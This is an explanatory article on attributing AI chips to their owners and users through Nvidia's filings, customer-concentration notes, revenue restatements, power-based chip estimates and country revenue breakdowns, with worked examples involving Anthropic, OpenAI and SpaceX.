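# Tracing AI chip and cloud purchases through supplier disclosures and trade data

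## How an AI chip reaches its user, and what record each step leaves

Tracing AI chips means using records that outsiders can obtain to work out which organizations have the specialized processors that train and run AI systems. Analysts call the result an attribution, meaning a quantity of chips assigned to a named owner or user. Most of the world's AI computing power comes from chips designed by Nvidia, an American company that has other firms manufacture them. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data center products. Server makers, resellers, cloud companies and sometimes financing vehicles stand between Nvidia and the people who use the chips. Each sale or rental leaves paperwork, most of it private.

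Regulators who restrict chip exports need to know where the restricted chips end up. Investors want to know how many buyers account for a chipmaker's revenue, and whether the company renting a data center can keep paying for it. Researchers compare AI developers by the chips attributed to each. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, also lists policymakers among its intended readers. Some people also want early notice when an organization, including one run largely by AI systems, gains far more computing power than its stated business explains.

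### One rack, from designer to sub-tenant

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* describes a cabinet-sized system of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation Nvidia launched in late 2024, and 36 general-purpose processors, linked to work as one machine. Nvidia usually sells the chips to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds them into a rack. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers Nvidia packaged itself brought in only about a fifth of its data center revenue. The server maker sells the finished rack to the company that will own it, or to a reseller that finds a buyer. The rack then goes into a data center, whose operator rents the computing to a tenant, which may rent some of it to others. Many racks skip steps. For example, a large cloud company can buy directly from Nvidia and keep the machine for its own work.

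| Step | Record | Who can see it | Parties it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to a server maker | Invoice; revenue in Nvidia's quarterly filing | Invoice: buyer and seller. Filing: anyone | Invoice: both. Filing: usually no customer |
| Server maker ships the rack | Bill of lading (the carrier's list of sender, recipient, goods and route); customs record if the rack crosses a border | Carrier, customs officials, and the public in countries that release the data | Sender and recipient, who may be a freight agent |
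| Reseller sells the rack | Invoice, often with a statement of who will use it | Buyer and seller; export officials who ask | Reseller and its declared customer |
| Owner takes delivery | Asset in the owner's accounts; loan documents if it borrowed | Anyone, if the owner publishes accounts; otherwise its lenders | Owner, with a sum of money and seldom a chip count |
| Operator switches it on | Power contracts, building permits, announced megawatts, satellite images | Largely public | Operator or developer, sometimes behind a project company |
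| Tenant rents computing | Cloud contract; the operator's total of contracted revenue not yet earned | Contract: the parties. Total: anyone | Contract: both. Total: usually only the operator |
| Sub-tenant rents from the tenant | Account details, bills, usage logs | The tenant, perhaps the operator | Whoever opened the account |

The public record starts with Nvidia's filings. Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver hardware to the immediate customer, and as Epoch AI points out, that customer can be a server assembler that will never run the chips. The filings also don't name the customer. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* concerns a buyer that Nvidia did not identify. Nvidia names customers more readily when it promotes a product. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company announced that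 its newest 72-chip rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was shipping at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle and Nebius. All five rent computing to others, so the list shows where the racks are but not who uses them.

Chip owners' accounts are of limited help in tracing purchases. The hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) regularly publish their capital spending but do not break out how much of it buys AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Their buildings are easier to observe. In aerial photographs of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies computing to OpenAI, Epoch AI could identify rows of cooling units and count 24 fans on each. But Epoch AI cautions that even pictures of that quality may not show who owns or uses a site's chips.

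Some rental contracts are easier to find in public records than others. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* examines the filings of companies that sell computing to the AI developer Anthropic and finds that the two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear only within larger totals. The prospectus of SpaceX, the rocket company that now also runs AI data centers, lists a smaller cloud agreement separately, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. A deal's visibility therefore depends less on its absolute size than on its size relative to the supplier's business and on whether the supplier is raising money from the public.

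Sub-tenants leave almost no record. Microsoft rents some computing from neoclouds, newer cloud companies whose main business is AI chips, and rents it on to its own customers. Outsiders have no routine way to match one of those customers to a building. Tenants rarely appear in a chip designer's own accounts, but Nvidia stated in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not name the company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that it is very likely OpenAI, which uses those words to describe itself.

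### Owner, operator, tenant and final user

The *owner* controls the chips as assets, whether or not it uses them. The *operator* runs the data center or cloud service that uses them. A *tenant* rents computing from an operator or from another tenant. The *final user* is the organization that decides what runs on the chips.

One corporate group can fill all of these roles. Google DeepMind trains its models mostly on machines that its parent company owns and operates. By contrast, cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's main partners are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic's are Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026. Drawing on Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports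 that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. On June 30, it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. A search of hardware buyers alone would therefore have made Anthropic look like a minor customer.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. SpaceX also operates the chips, and Anthropic, as the tenant, is their final user. Because a chip's owner and user can be different companies, Epoch AI counts them separately, listing the same chips under the cloud company in its count of owners and under the developer in its count of users.

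Other deals involve more parties. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Anthropic's lease of more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal, borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Separate project companies own the buildings. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf sponsors those companies, and a cloud firm called Fluidstack rents the finished space from them and provides it to Anthropic along with operating services. In the terms above, AI XPV Platform is the owner, Fluidstack is the operator, and Anthropic is the tenant and final user, while TeraWulf's project companies are the landlords. An invoice for the racks would name AI XPV Platform, which does no AI work. A unit of the investment firm Apollo put $800 million of equity into AI XPV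 Platform and in effect owns it, according to 董 in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting.

It is not always clear who decides what runs on a chip. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell access to other developers' models on their own cloud services. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for a paying customer, OpenAI may have no power to move those machines to research, which would make Microsoft the final user under the definition here. The customer is not the final user because it controls no chips. Epoch AI instead assigns these machines according to who pays for them. It leaves them out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI does not pay for them, and includes the corresponding machines in Anthropic's total because Anthropic does. It estimates that this choice could change a developer's total by about 10 to 25 percent.

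### The inference from a record to a user

Anyone who reads a record and concludes that a certain organization commands a certain number of chips relies on four premises:

1. The record names a party.
2. That party received the chips.
3. It still has them.
4. It decides what runs on them.

The 16 percent customer is anonymous, so the inference can't begin. Even when a buyer is named, delivery can be in doubt, because many press reports describe planned purchases. Meta said in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation before Blackwell) that year, and Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it did. Delivered chips also take time to put into use. In its model of CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes that about three months passed between Nvidia booking a sale and CoreWeave switching the chips on in early 2025, and that this lag shrank to about five weeks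 by the end of the year.

Continued possession is the premise that analysts most often have to assume, because a resale creates no duty to correct the earlier record. Epoch AI, for instance, assumes that none of the chips it counts as smuggled to China came from the stocks credited to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or SpaceX's AI subsidiary xAI. This is plausible because those companies have large data centers to fill and a lot to lose, but it would be a much weaker assumption for a small cloud company with no public accounts. The last premise, control, routinely fails for legitimate reasons, such as when Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX.

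All four premises have to be true, so modest doubts about each add up. An analyst who is 90 percent sure of each one, given those before it, should be only about 66 percent sure of the conclusion (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). These figures are illustrative, but they show that an attribution can be rather shaky even when each step is well supported.

### Turning dollars and megawatts into chips

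Records seldom count chips. They give sums of money or amounts of electrical power, and analysts convert these into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e, named after Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022. Epoch AI defines it by rated speed on 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision number format common in AI work:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second. A GB200 chip, the kind in the rack described above, counts as 2.53 H100e, so the full rack of 72 counts as about 182. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66. These ratings come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI warns that real performance depends heavily on software, networking and the type of work, and can differ substantially from the rating.

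**Dollars per chip.** Epoch AI puts the price of GB200 racks, including networking, at typically under $50,000 per chip, or less than $3.6 million per rack. The estimates it collects range from $2.6 million per rack (the bank HSBC) to between $3.2 million and $3.5 million (SemiAnalysis). Apple reportedly paid up to $4 million per rack for the later GB300 chip. Nvidia's revenue per chip is lower than the buyer's cost, because other companies supply some of the parts and Nvidia reports networking separately. Epoch AI therefore uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GB200 for Nvidia's revenue. Applying its price model to Nvidia's reported revenue, Epoch AI estimated that 2.54 million Blackwell chips had shipped by October 2025, about 15 percent fewer than the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced.

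Even a rough chip price can reveal an error in a reported figure. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for the Abilene data center. At $50,000 each, the chips would cost $20 billion. Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion covered a later expansion or equipment other than computers, and adds that the 400,000-chip phase was still incomplete in April 2026.

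It is also hard to infer computing power from a spending total without knowing the chip generation. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, a dollar spent on GB200 chips bought about 1.8 times as much rated computing power as a dollar spent on H100s, and a dollar spent on GB300s bought about 2.3 times as much.

**H100e per megawatt.** Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene had about 510,000 H100e on 590 megawatts of IT power (power for computing equipment only) in March 2026. That gives 864 H100e per megawatt. The chip count is unusually firm because Crusoe, the site's developer, disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The other rates below come from per-chip figures in Epoch AI's documentation; the H100 and GB200 rates are calculated by dividing its numbers.

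| Hardware | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | about 690 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 W | 754 |
| Stargate Abilene, whole site | – | – | 864 |
| OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips, end of 2025 | – | – | about 945 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 W | about 1,210 |

Abilene is a Blackwell site, but its rate is well below the GB200's. Dividing its 590 megawatts by the roughly 200,000 chips implied there gives about 2,900 watts per chip, some 40 percent more than the per-chip estimate. The site's capacity probably includes headroom, or equipment that the per-chip figure leaves out. Abilene's rate of 864 is therefore suitable for an announced site capacity, while a higher rate is suitable for a measured power draw. When Epoch AI applied the Abilene rate to CoreWeave, the result was about 6 percent below its more detailed estimate of that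 company's fleet. The match is partly luck, since at least half of CoreWeave's chips were the less efficient Hoppers.

Epoch AI allows the rate to be off by a factor of 0.8 to 1.25 for a fleet of Nvidia chips and TPUs in unknown proportions. The error can be larger when a company announces megawatts without saying whether the figure covers only IT equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. If it covers the whole facility, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and so is the chip count.

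## What chipmakers' filings say about their largest customers

ASC 280, the US accounting standard for reporting results by business segment, requires a publicly traded company to disclose when a single customer brings in 10 percent or more of its revenue. The company must report the amount and the segments that made the sales, but it does not have to name the customer. Companies under common control count as one customer, so a seller has to add up its sales to all of a buyer's subsidiaries.

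Until 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had its own stricter rule that required a company to name any 10 percent customer whose loss would seriously harm the business. The SEC then replaced this with a general duty to describe any important dependence on particular customers.

The rule covers only customers that buy directly from the filing company. Suppose a cloud company orders servers from five independent manufacturers, and each buys $3 billion of Nvidia chips to fill the order. The cloud company will end up with $15 billion of Nvidia's chips, but ASC 280 does not require Nvidia to mention it. Nvidia has to report a manufacturer only if that manufacturer's orders for all its clients reach the threshold.

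The threshold is a share of the seller's revenue, so a small supplier has to disclose much smaller buyers than a large one. Supermicro had revenue of about $22 billion in the year to June 2025, so it had to report any customer worth $2.2 billion or more. Nvidia's threshold for the year to January 2026 was $21.6 billion. The accounts of a middleman like Supermicro can therefore be more informative than Nvidia's about a medium-sized buyer. AMD, Broadcom and Dell also sell AI hardware and report under the same American rules.

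### Nvidia's customer notes

Nvidia reports its customer percentages in a note to its accounts. Its fiscal years end in late January, and fiscal 2026 ended on January 25, 2026. The annual figures below come from its annual report, filed in February 2026. Most of the others come from Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the three months to July 26, and from the previous quarter's report.

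| Period | Nvidia's revenue | Direct customers at 10% or more | 10% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | 13% | $6.1 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | 12%, 11%, 11% | $13.0 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | 22%, 14% | $21.6 billion |
| Quarter to July 2024 | $30.0 billion | 14%, 11%, 11%, 10% | $3.0 billion |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $44.1 billion | 16%, 14% | $4.4 billion |
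| Quarter to July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 23%, 16% | $4.7 billion |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 21%, 17%, 16% | $8.2 billion |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 16% | $9.6 billion |
| Half year to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | 16%, 15%, 13% | $17.8 billion |

In fiscal 2026, the two customers Nvidia listed spent about $47.5 billion and $30.2 billion, together more than Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2024.

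The notes do not show whether the same customers appear from one period to the next. Nvidia's report for the quarter to July 2025 labeled the two buyers Customer A and Customer B, so readers could at least match the customers in the quarterly and half-year figures, but the 2026 notes have no such labels.

### How much a customer can buy without appearing

In the quarter to July 2026, a direct customer could spend almost $9.6 billion without appearing in the note. At Epoch AI's figure of about $50,000 per GB200 chip, that would buy about 190,000 chips, nearly as many as the roughly 200,000 at the entire Stargate campus in Abilene in March 2026.

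The true limit may be higher, because the threshold depends on what Nvidia receives, not the price of the finished rack. Epoch AI's lower figure, for Nvidia's revenue alone, is $33,000 to $42,000 per chip. At that rate, a server maker that bought only the chips could buy between 230,000 and 290,000 of them and stay under $9.6 billion.

The reporting threshold also rises with Nvidia's revenue. A customer that spent $8 billion in the quarter to July 2025 would have accounted for 17 percent of revenue, and Nvidia would have had to report it. The same spending a year later would have accounted for only 8 percent, which is below the threshold. In the quarter to October 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion, so the threshold was $11.6 billion.

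Two of Nvidia's customers seem to have dropped out of the note in 2026 while still buying on a very large scale. Nvidia listed three customers for the April quarter, one for the July quarter, and three for the half year. Subtracting the April-quarter figures from the half-year figures gives an estimate of what the two missing customers spent in the July quarter. Without the half-year list, Nvidia would appear to have become far less dependent on a few buyers.

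The largest customer in the April quarter spent about $17.1 billion. It can't be the 16 percent customer of the July quarter, because its half-year total would then be about $32.5 billion, or 18 percent, and Nvidia listed no customer that large. It must therefore have spent less than $9.6 billion in the July quarter. That makes it the 15 percent customer for the half year, since the only other possibility, 13 percent, would leave no customer who could be the 15 percent one. The same reasoning determines the other two customers' shares, except for which of them had 16 percent in the April quarter and which had 17.

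| Customer | April quarter | July quarter | Half year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21%, $17.1 billion | Not listed; $8.2–9.6 billion | 15%, $26.7 billion |
| Second | 16% or 17%, $13.1–13.9 billion | 16%, $15.4 billion | 16%, $28.5 billion |
| Third | 16% or 17%, $13.1–13.9 billion | Not listed; $8.0–9.6 billion | 13%, $23.1 billion |

The ranges for the two unlisted amounts allow for Nvidia's rounding to whole percentages. At $50,000 per chip, each of these customers could have bought at least 160,000 chips in the July quarter. The three customers' combined share of revenue fell from 54 percent to roughly a third, but the July note covers only 16 percent of revenue.

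Nvidia's note on accounts receivable, the bills customers have yet to pay, gives a partial view of customers below the threshold of 10 percent of revenue. Five direct customers accounted for 22, 14, 13, 11 and 10 percent of receivables on July 26, 2026. Receivables totaled $63.1 billion, so each of the five owed Nvidia about $6 billion or more, and the largest debtor owed about $13.9 billion. Only one direct customer had reached 10 percent of revenue in the same quarter.

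These percentages of receivables don't measure purchases, because payment terms vary. Nvidia usually expects payment shortly after delivery, but it has given some customers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large data center projects. A customer with a year to pay can owe far more than it bought in the latest quarter, while one that pays at once may owe nothing. The receivables do show that several very large buyers were missing from the July revenue note, consistent with the subtraction above.

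### Direct and indirect customers

Nvidia defines direct customers as companies that buy from it, and indirect customers as companies that get its products through a direct customer. The definitions have stayed the same, but the kinds of company Nvidia gives as examples have changed.

Nvidia listed graphics card makers, distributors, system integrators and two kinds of server manufacturer as examples of direct customers in its report for the quarter to July 2025. Original equipment manufacturers, such as Dell, sell servers under their own brands. Original design manufacturers build machines that other companies brand or specify, often for cloud providers. Nvidia listed cloud providers as indirect customers, along with consumer internet companies, other businesses and the public sector.

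By February 2026, Nvidia had added cloud providers and AI model makers to its list of direct customers. It also listed both as indirect customers, alongside "Neocloud builders", which it renamed "AI Clouds" in its next report. A company can be both a direct and an indirect customer, for example by buying some chips from Nvidia and others inside Dell servers. The customer note counts only its direct purchases, so a hyperscaler listed at 16 percent may account for considerably more of Nvidia's sales.

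The longer list may describe an older practice. Nvidia's July 2025 report already said that some customers bought directly from the company and then finished building the systems themselves or hired an integrator. The amounts also suggest that large American buyers were purchasing directly at that time. Customer A's 23 percent came to about $10.8 billion, more than the $8.9 billion that Nvidia later attributed to all direct customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many of the manufacturers are based.

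The figures for the April 2026 quarter support a stronger conclusion, that all three listed customers must have had American headquarters. Each spent at least $12.6 billion, while all the Taiwanese customers together spent $12.0 billion, and customers from China and the rest of the world spent even less. This rules out Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta. The three could still be hyperscalers that buy directly and would own the chips, or American server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which would resell them.

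Nvidia used to publish estimates of revenue from large indirect customers, which are more useful for tracing purchases. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, it estimated that one indirect customer, which bought mainly through system integrators and distributors, accounted for about 19 percent of revenue. The largest direct customer that year accounted for 13 percent, so a list of direct customers would have left out the biggest source of demand.

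By August 2025, Nvidia's customer note no longer gave a share for any indirect customer, and neither the fiscal 2026 report nor the two quarterly reports that followed restored one. Nvidia now tells investors only that its revenue is concentrated among a limited number of direct and indirect customers. It still tracks at least some sales past the first buyer, since it estimates how much of its sales to Taiwanese companies goes on to American and European ones. Nvidia therefore probably still has the data on indirect customers but chose to stop disclosing their shares.

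### Four customers from the wrong year

In August 2025, after Nvidia disclosed that two customers accounted for 23 and 16 percent of its revenue, some press reports added four more from the same filing, at 14, 11, 11 and 10 percent. By that count, six companies provided 85 percent of revenue.

Nvidia did report the four figures, but for the quarter to July 2024. Companies include the previous year's numbers for comparison, and Nvidia had put them in the paragraph after the one on Customers A and B. For the quarter to July 2025, it listed only those two customers, at 23 and 16 percent. A year later, it repeated just those two figures as the comparison for its new results.

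The mistake has a large effect on any estimate based on it. Applying the four shares, which total 46 percent, to revenue in the 2025 quarter attributes about $21.5 billion of purchases to four customers for which the filing gives no figure. The correct quarter's revenue gives $13.8 billion.

Over that year, the number of Nvidia's direct customers above the threshold fell from four to two, and their combined share of revenue fell from 46 to 39 percent. The largest customer's share rose from 14 to 23 percent. Treating all six figures as current would also misstate the trend by showing an extraordinary increase in concentration.

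### One company's purchases, found by subtraction

Nvidia's revenue tables can show more than its customer notes. In May 2026 Nvidia began splitting its data center revenue into two lines, and it published figures for the previous two years split the same way. The Hyperscale line covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The other line, AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise, covers AI data centers in other industries and countries.

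Three months later, Nvidia republished the table with revised figures for past quarters. It had moved one unnamed company, including its past revenue, to Hyperscale because of "a change in their business model." Subtracting the May Hyperscale figures from the August ones gives the revenue Nvidia associated with that company in each quarter.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale, May table ($ billion) | Hyperscale, August table ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
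|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.69 | 10.93 | 0.24 | 0.9% |
| July 2024 | 10.62 | 13.42 | 2.80 | 9.3% |
| October 2024 | 13.39 | 15.64 | 2.25 | 6.4% |
| January 2025 | 19.09 | 19.95 | 0.85 | 2.2% |
| April 2025 | 17.60 | 22.26 | 4.66 | 10.6% |
| July 2025 | 23.88 | 24.17 | 0.29 | 0.6% |
| October 2025 | 30.34 | 35.14 | 4.80 | 8.4% |
| January 2026 | 33.81 | 42.21 | 8.40 | 12.3% |
| April 2026 | 37.87 | 43.05 | 5.18 | 6.3% |

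The differences, calculated before rounding, add up to $29.46 billion. In every quarter, the other data center line falls by exactly the amount that Hyperscale gains. This is consistent with Nvidia moving a single company between the two lines, and Nvidia mentions no other change.

In fiscal 2026 the company accounted for $18.1 billion, or 8.4 percent, of Nvidia's revenue. Although it spent $8.4 billion in its busiest quarter, it would not have appeared in the annual customer note even if it had bought every chip directly, because its share for the year was below the 10 percent disclosure threshold.

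In the April 2025 quarter, the company's $4.66 billion was 10.6 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Had it bought all of that directly from Nvidia, the customer note should have included a buyer at 11 percent, but the note lists only customers at 16 and 14 percent. At least $0.25 billion must therefore have come through a server maker or another direct customer. This means Nvidia includes indirect purchases when it sorts revenue into the two revenue lines, so the subtraction comes closer to identifying the chips' eventual owner than the customer note does.

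#### Is the company SpaceX?

The unnamed company is probably SpaceX, including its AI subsidiary xAI. Nvidia has not identified the company in these filings, so this is an inference from timing, size and the pattern of purchases.

The best evidence is the timing of the change. Anthropic signed its first deal for SpaceX's computing capacity in May 2026, and Nvidia reclassified the company in the quarter that ran from late April to late July. An AI developer that had bought chips for its own models and then began renting them out would become a public cloud under Nvidia's definition.

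The size of the purchases rules out some alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing capacity, so they are unlikely to account for almost $30 billion of hardware in a line that classifies sales by buyer. CoreWeave buys hardware on a large scale, but it was a cloud company throughout the period. The major public clouds and consumer internet companies belonged in Hyperscale from the start.

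The purchases are also uneven, as one would expect from a company that fills a few very large sites in stages. They fell to $0.29 billion in the quarter to July 2025 and rose to $4.80 billion in the next. The earliest purchases also roughly match xAI's announced chip count. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI, said in September 2024 that xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis was running with 100,000 H100 chips. The company in Nvidia's tables accounted for $3.04 billion over the two quarters to July 2024, which would be about $30,000 per chip for 100,000 chips, a plausible price for an H100.

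This evidence does not rule out another company whose business changed less publicly. A merger or a new cloud service there could have led to the same move, and another builder might have bought chips on a similar schedule. SpaceX's accounts could provide a better test. Its spending on AI equipment, plus the cost of any that financing companies bought for it, should be at least as large as the differences in the table, allowing for differences in delivery timing around the end of a quarter. A much smaller total would be strong evidence against the inference.

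An analyst who identified the customer correctly would still have to convert the $29.46 billion into a number of chips, and that total covers both Hopper and Blackwell chips, which sold at different prices.

The method worked because Nvidia moved only one company between revenue lines and published past revenue under both the old and new classifications. It can't be extended past April 2026 because no later table uses the old classification. Nvidia seems to have kept the new one. According to secwatch.observer, revenue in the second line reached $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 195 percent in a year. That growth rate fits the restated figure of $16.1 billion for the quarter a year earlier, whereas the original figure of $20.9 billion would have given growth of about 128 percent.

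### Where Nvidia does name a customer

Nvidia sometimes names a customer when it takes on a financial obligation connected to that customer. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an affiliate of OpenAI. The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which affiliates of the developer SB Energy are building. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

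The guarantee identifies the future tenant, the location and the power capacity, which Nvidia's customer notes never provide together. But it contains no information about chips already delivered. Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases to be finished in fiscal 2029, and most of the guarantees start only when the leases do. Adding the 4.25 gigawatts to OpenAI's present computing power would therefore count capacity that hasn't been built.

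By July 2026, Nvidia had also committed $36 billion to renting computing from AI cloud companies that buy its hardware. The commitment shrinks if those companies rent the capacity to someone else at a better price. Nvidia may also use some of the capacity for its own research. It does not name the companies in its description of the commitments or report how much of the capacity it has used. A sale to one of them therefore may not reflect demand from users other than Nvidia.

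Nvidia's investments raise a similar problem. It put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter to April 2026, and said that some of the companies were AI model makers that might use its products through the cloud. In its customer note, Nvidia reports a purchase the same way whether or not it helped finance the company behind the purchase.

### The missing report for October 2026

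Nvidia's latest filed customer note is in its July 2026 report. The company normally files its quarterly report on the day it announces results, but on November 17 it announced results for the quarter to October 25 without filing the report. In commentary accompanying the results, Nvidia promised the report "in the coming weeks" and referred investors to a supplement on its website, according to footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026).

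On December 4, the deadline for its 10-Q quarterly report, Nvidia notified the SEC that it could not file on time because of material weaknesses in its controls, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). A material weakness is a gap in a company's procedures serious enough that a significant accounting error could go unnoticed. Nvidia also told investors to stop relying on its earlier assessments of those controls and on the related opinion from its auditor, PwC. An independent board review is examining undisclosed ties involving senior executives.

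Nvidia's explanation for the delay in filing its 10-Q is mainly about its leadership. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, quotes the company's finding that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone". *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang's testimony to Congress also contributed to the delay.

The SEC is also investigating Nvidia. IANS's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal, says the inquiry includes whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, though its full scope is unknown. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* adds that the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. Neither article connects the inquiry to the customer percentages.

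The customer notes are still the best available evidence of what Nvidia's direct customers bought. PwC's withdrawn opinion concerned the procedures behind the accounts, and its withdrawal is not a finding that the revenue or customer figures are wrong. But the 22 and 14 percent shares for fiscal 2026 come from the same annual report as that opinion, so they now carry less assurance than when Nvidia published them. A correction to the revenue figures could also change the restated-table calculation, which uses them to work out shares of revenue and quarterly differences.

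## Country figures: headquarters, billing address and destination

Nvidia's filings name almost no customers, but they break down its revenue by country. These figures are easy to misread because the country of a sale can mean several things. Suppose an American cloud company orders AI servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer. The manufacturer has Nvidia send the bill to its office in Singapore and the chips to its factory in Mexico. The finished servers go to a data center in Malaysia, where a Japanese company rents them.

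| Meaning of "country" | In this example | Where outsiders might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the direct customer | Taiwan | Nvidia's revenue table since October 2025 |
| Billing address | Singapore | Nvidia's revenue table before then |
| Shipping destination | Mexico, then Malaysia | Customs records and national trade statistics |
| Place of installation | Malaysia | Building permits, power contracts, satellite images |
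| Location of the final user | Japan | The rental contract, if either party discloses it |

Nvidia's current table would list this sale under Taiwan, even though an American company owns the servers, because that company bought nothing directly from Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) warns that the end customer and shipping destination may be in a different location from the headquarters it reports.

### Nvidia's switch from billing address to headquarters

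Until July 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to the country of the customer's billing address. In its report for the quarter to October 2025, it switched to the country of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years to match. Nvidia said the new method gives "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue."

Nvidia's country figures for fiscal 2025, the year to January 2025, are available by both billing address and headquarters. The billing figures below come from Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)*, and the headquarters figures come from Nvidia's next annual report.

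| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing address ($ billion) | By headquarters ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Included in Other |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Under the new method, all the customers on the Other line, including any Singaporean ones, account for $4.4 billion. At least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion on the old Singapore line must therefore have come from American, Taiwanese or Chinese companies. The China line rose by $7.9 billion, so Chinese companies made at least $7.9 billion of purchases through billing addresses outside China.

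By headquarters, China's share of revenue fell from 19 percent in fiscal 2025 to 9 percent in fiscal 2026, while the American share rose from 59 percent to 69. The fiscal 2025 figures as originally reported were 13 percent for China and 47 percent for the United States, so comparing them with the fiscal 2026 figures understates China's decline and overstates the American increase.

The timing of the switch has drawn suspicion because it came shortly after Nvidia privately blocked sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating over possible export violations (Rogelberg, 2026, *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*). Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, told Rogelberg that public information can't establish whether the two events were connected. Neither table would have helped much in tracing Megaspeed's purchases.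 The old one mixed Singaporean companies with multinationals that used Singapore for invoices, and the new one puts Singaporean companies in Other if they buy directly, or under a server maker's country if they buy through one.

### Singapore: many invoices, few deliveries

In fiscal 2025, Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address. Chips shipped there accounted for less than 2 percent of revenue, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), which quotes a Financial Times account of Nvidia's annual report. Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean minister, put physical deliveries at less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025).

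Even a small share of Nvidia's revenue can represent a lot of hardware. Two percent of fiscal 2025 revenue was $2.6 billion, enough for about 87,000 H100s at $30,000 each. A figure for Nvidia's own deliveries could also exclude servers that a manufacturer built elsewhere and sent to Singapore, as in a fraud case there.

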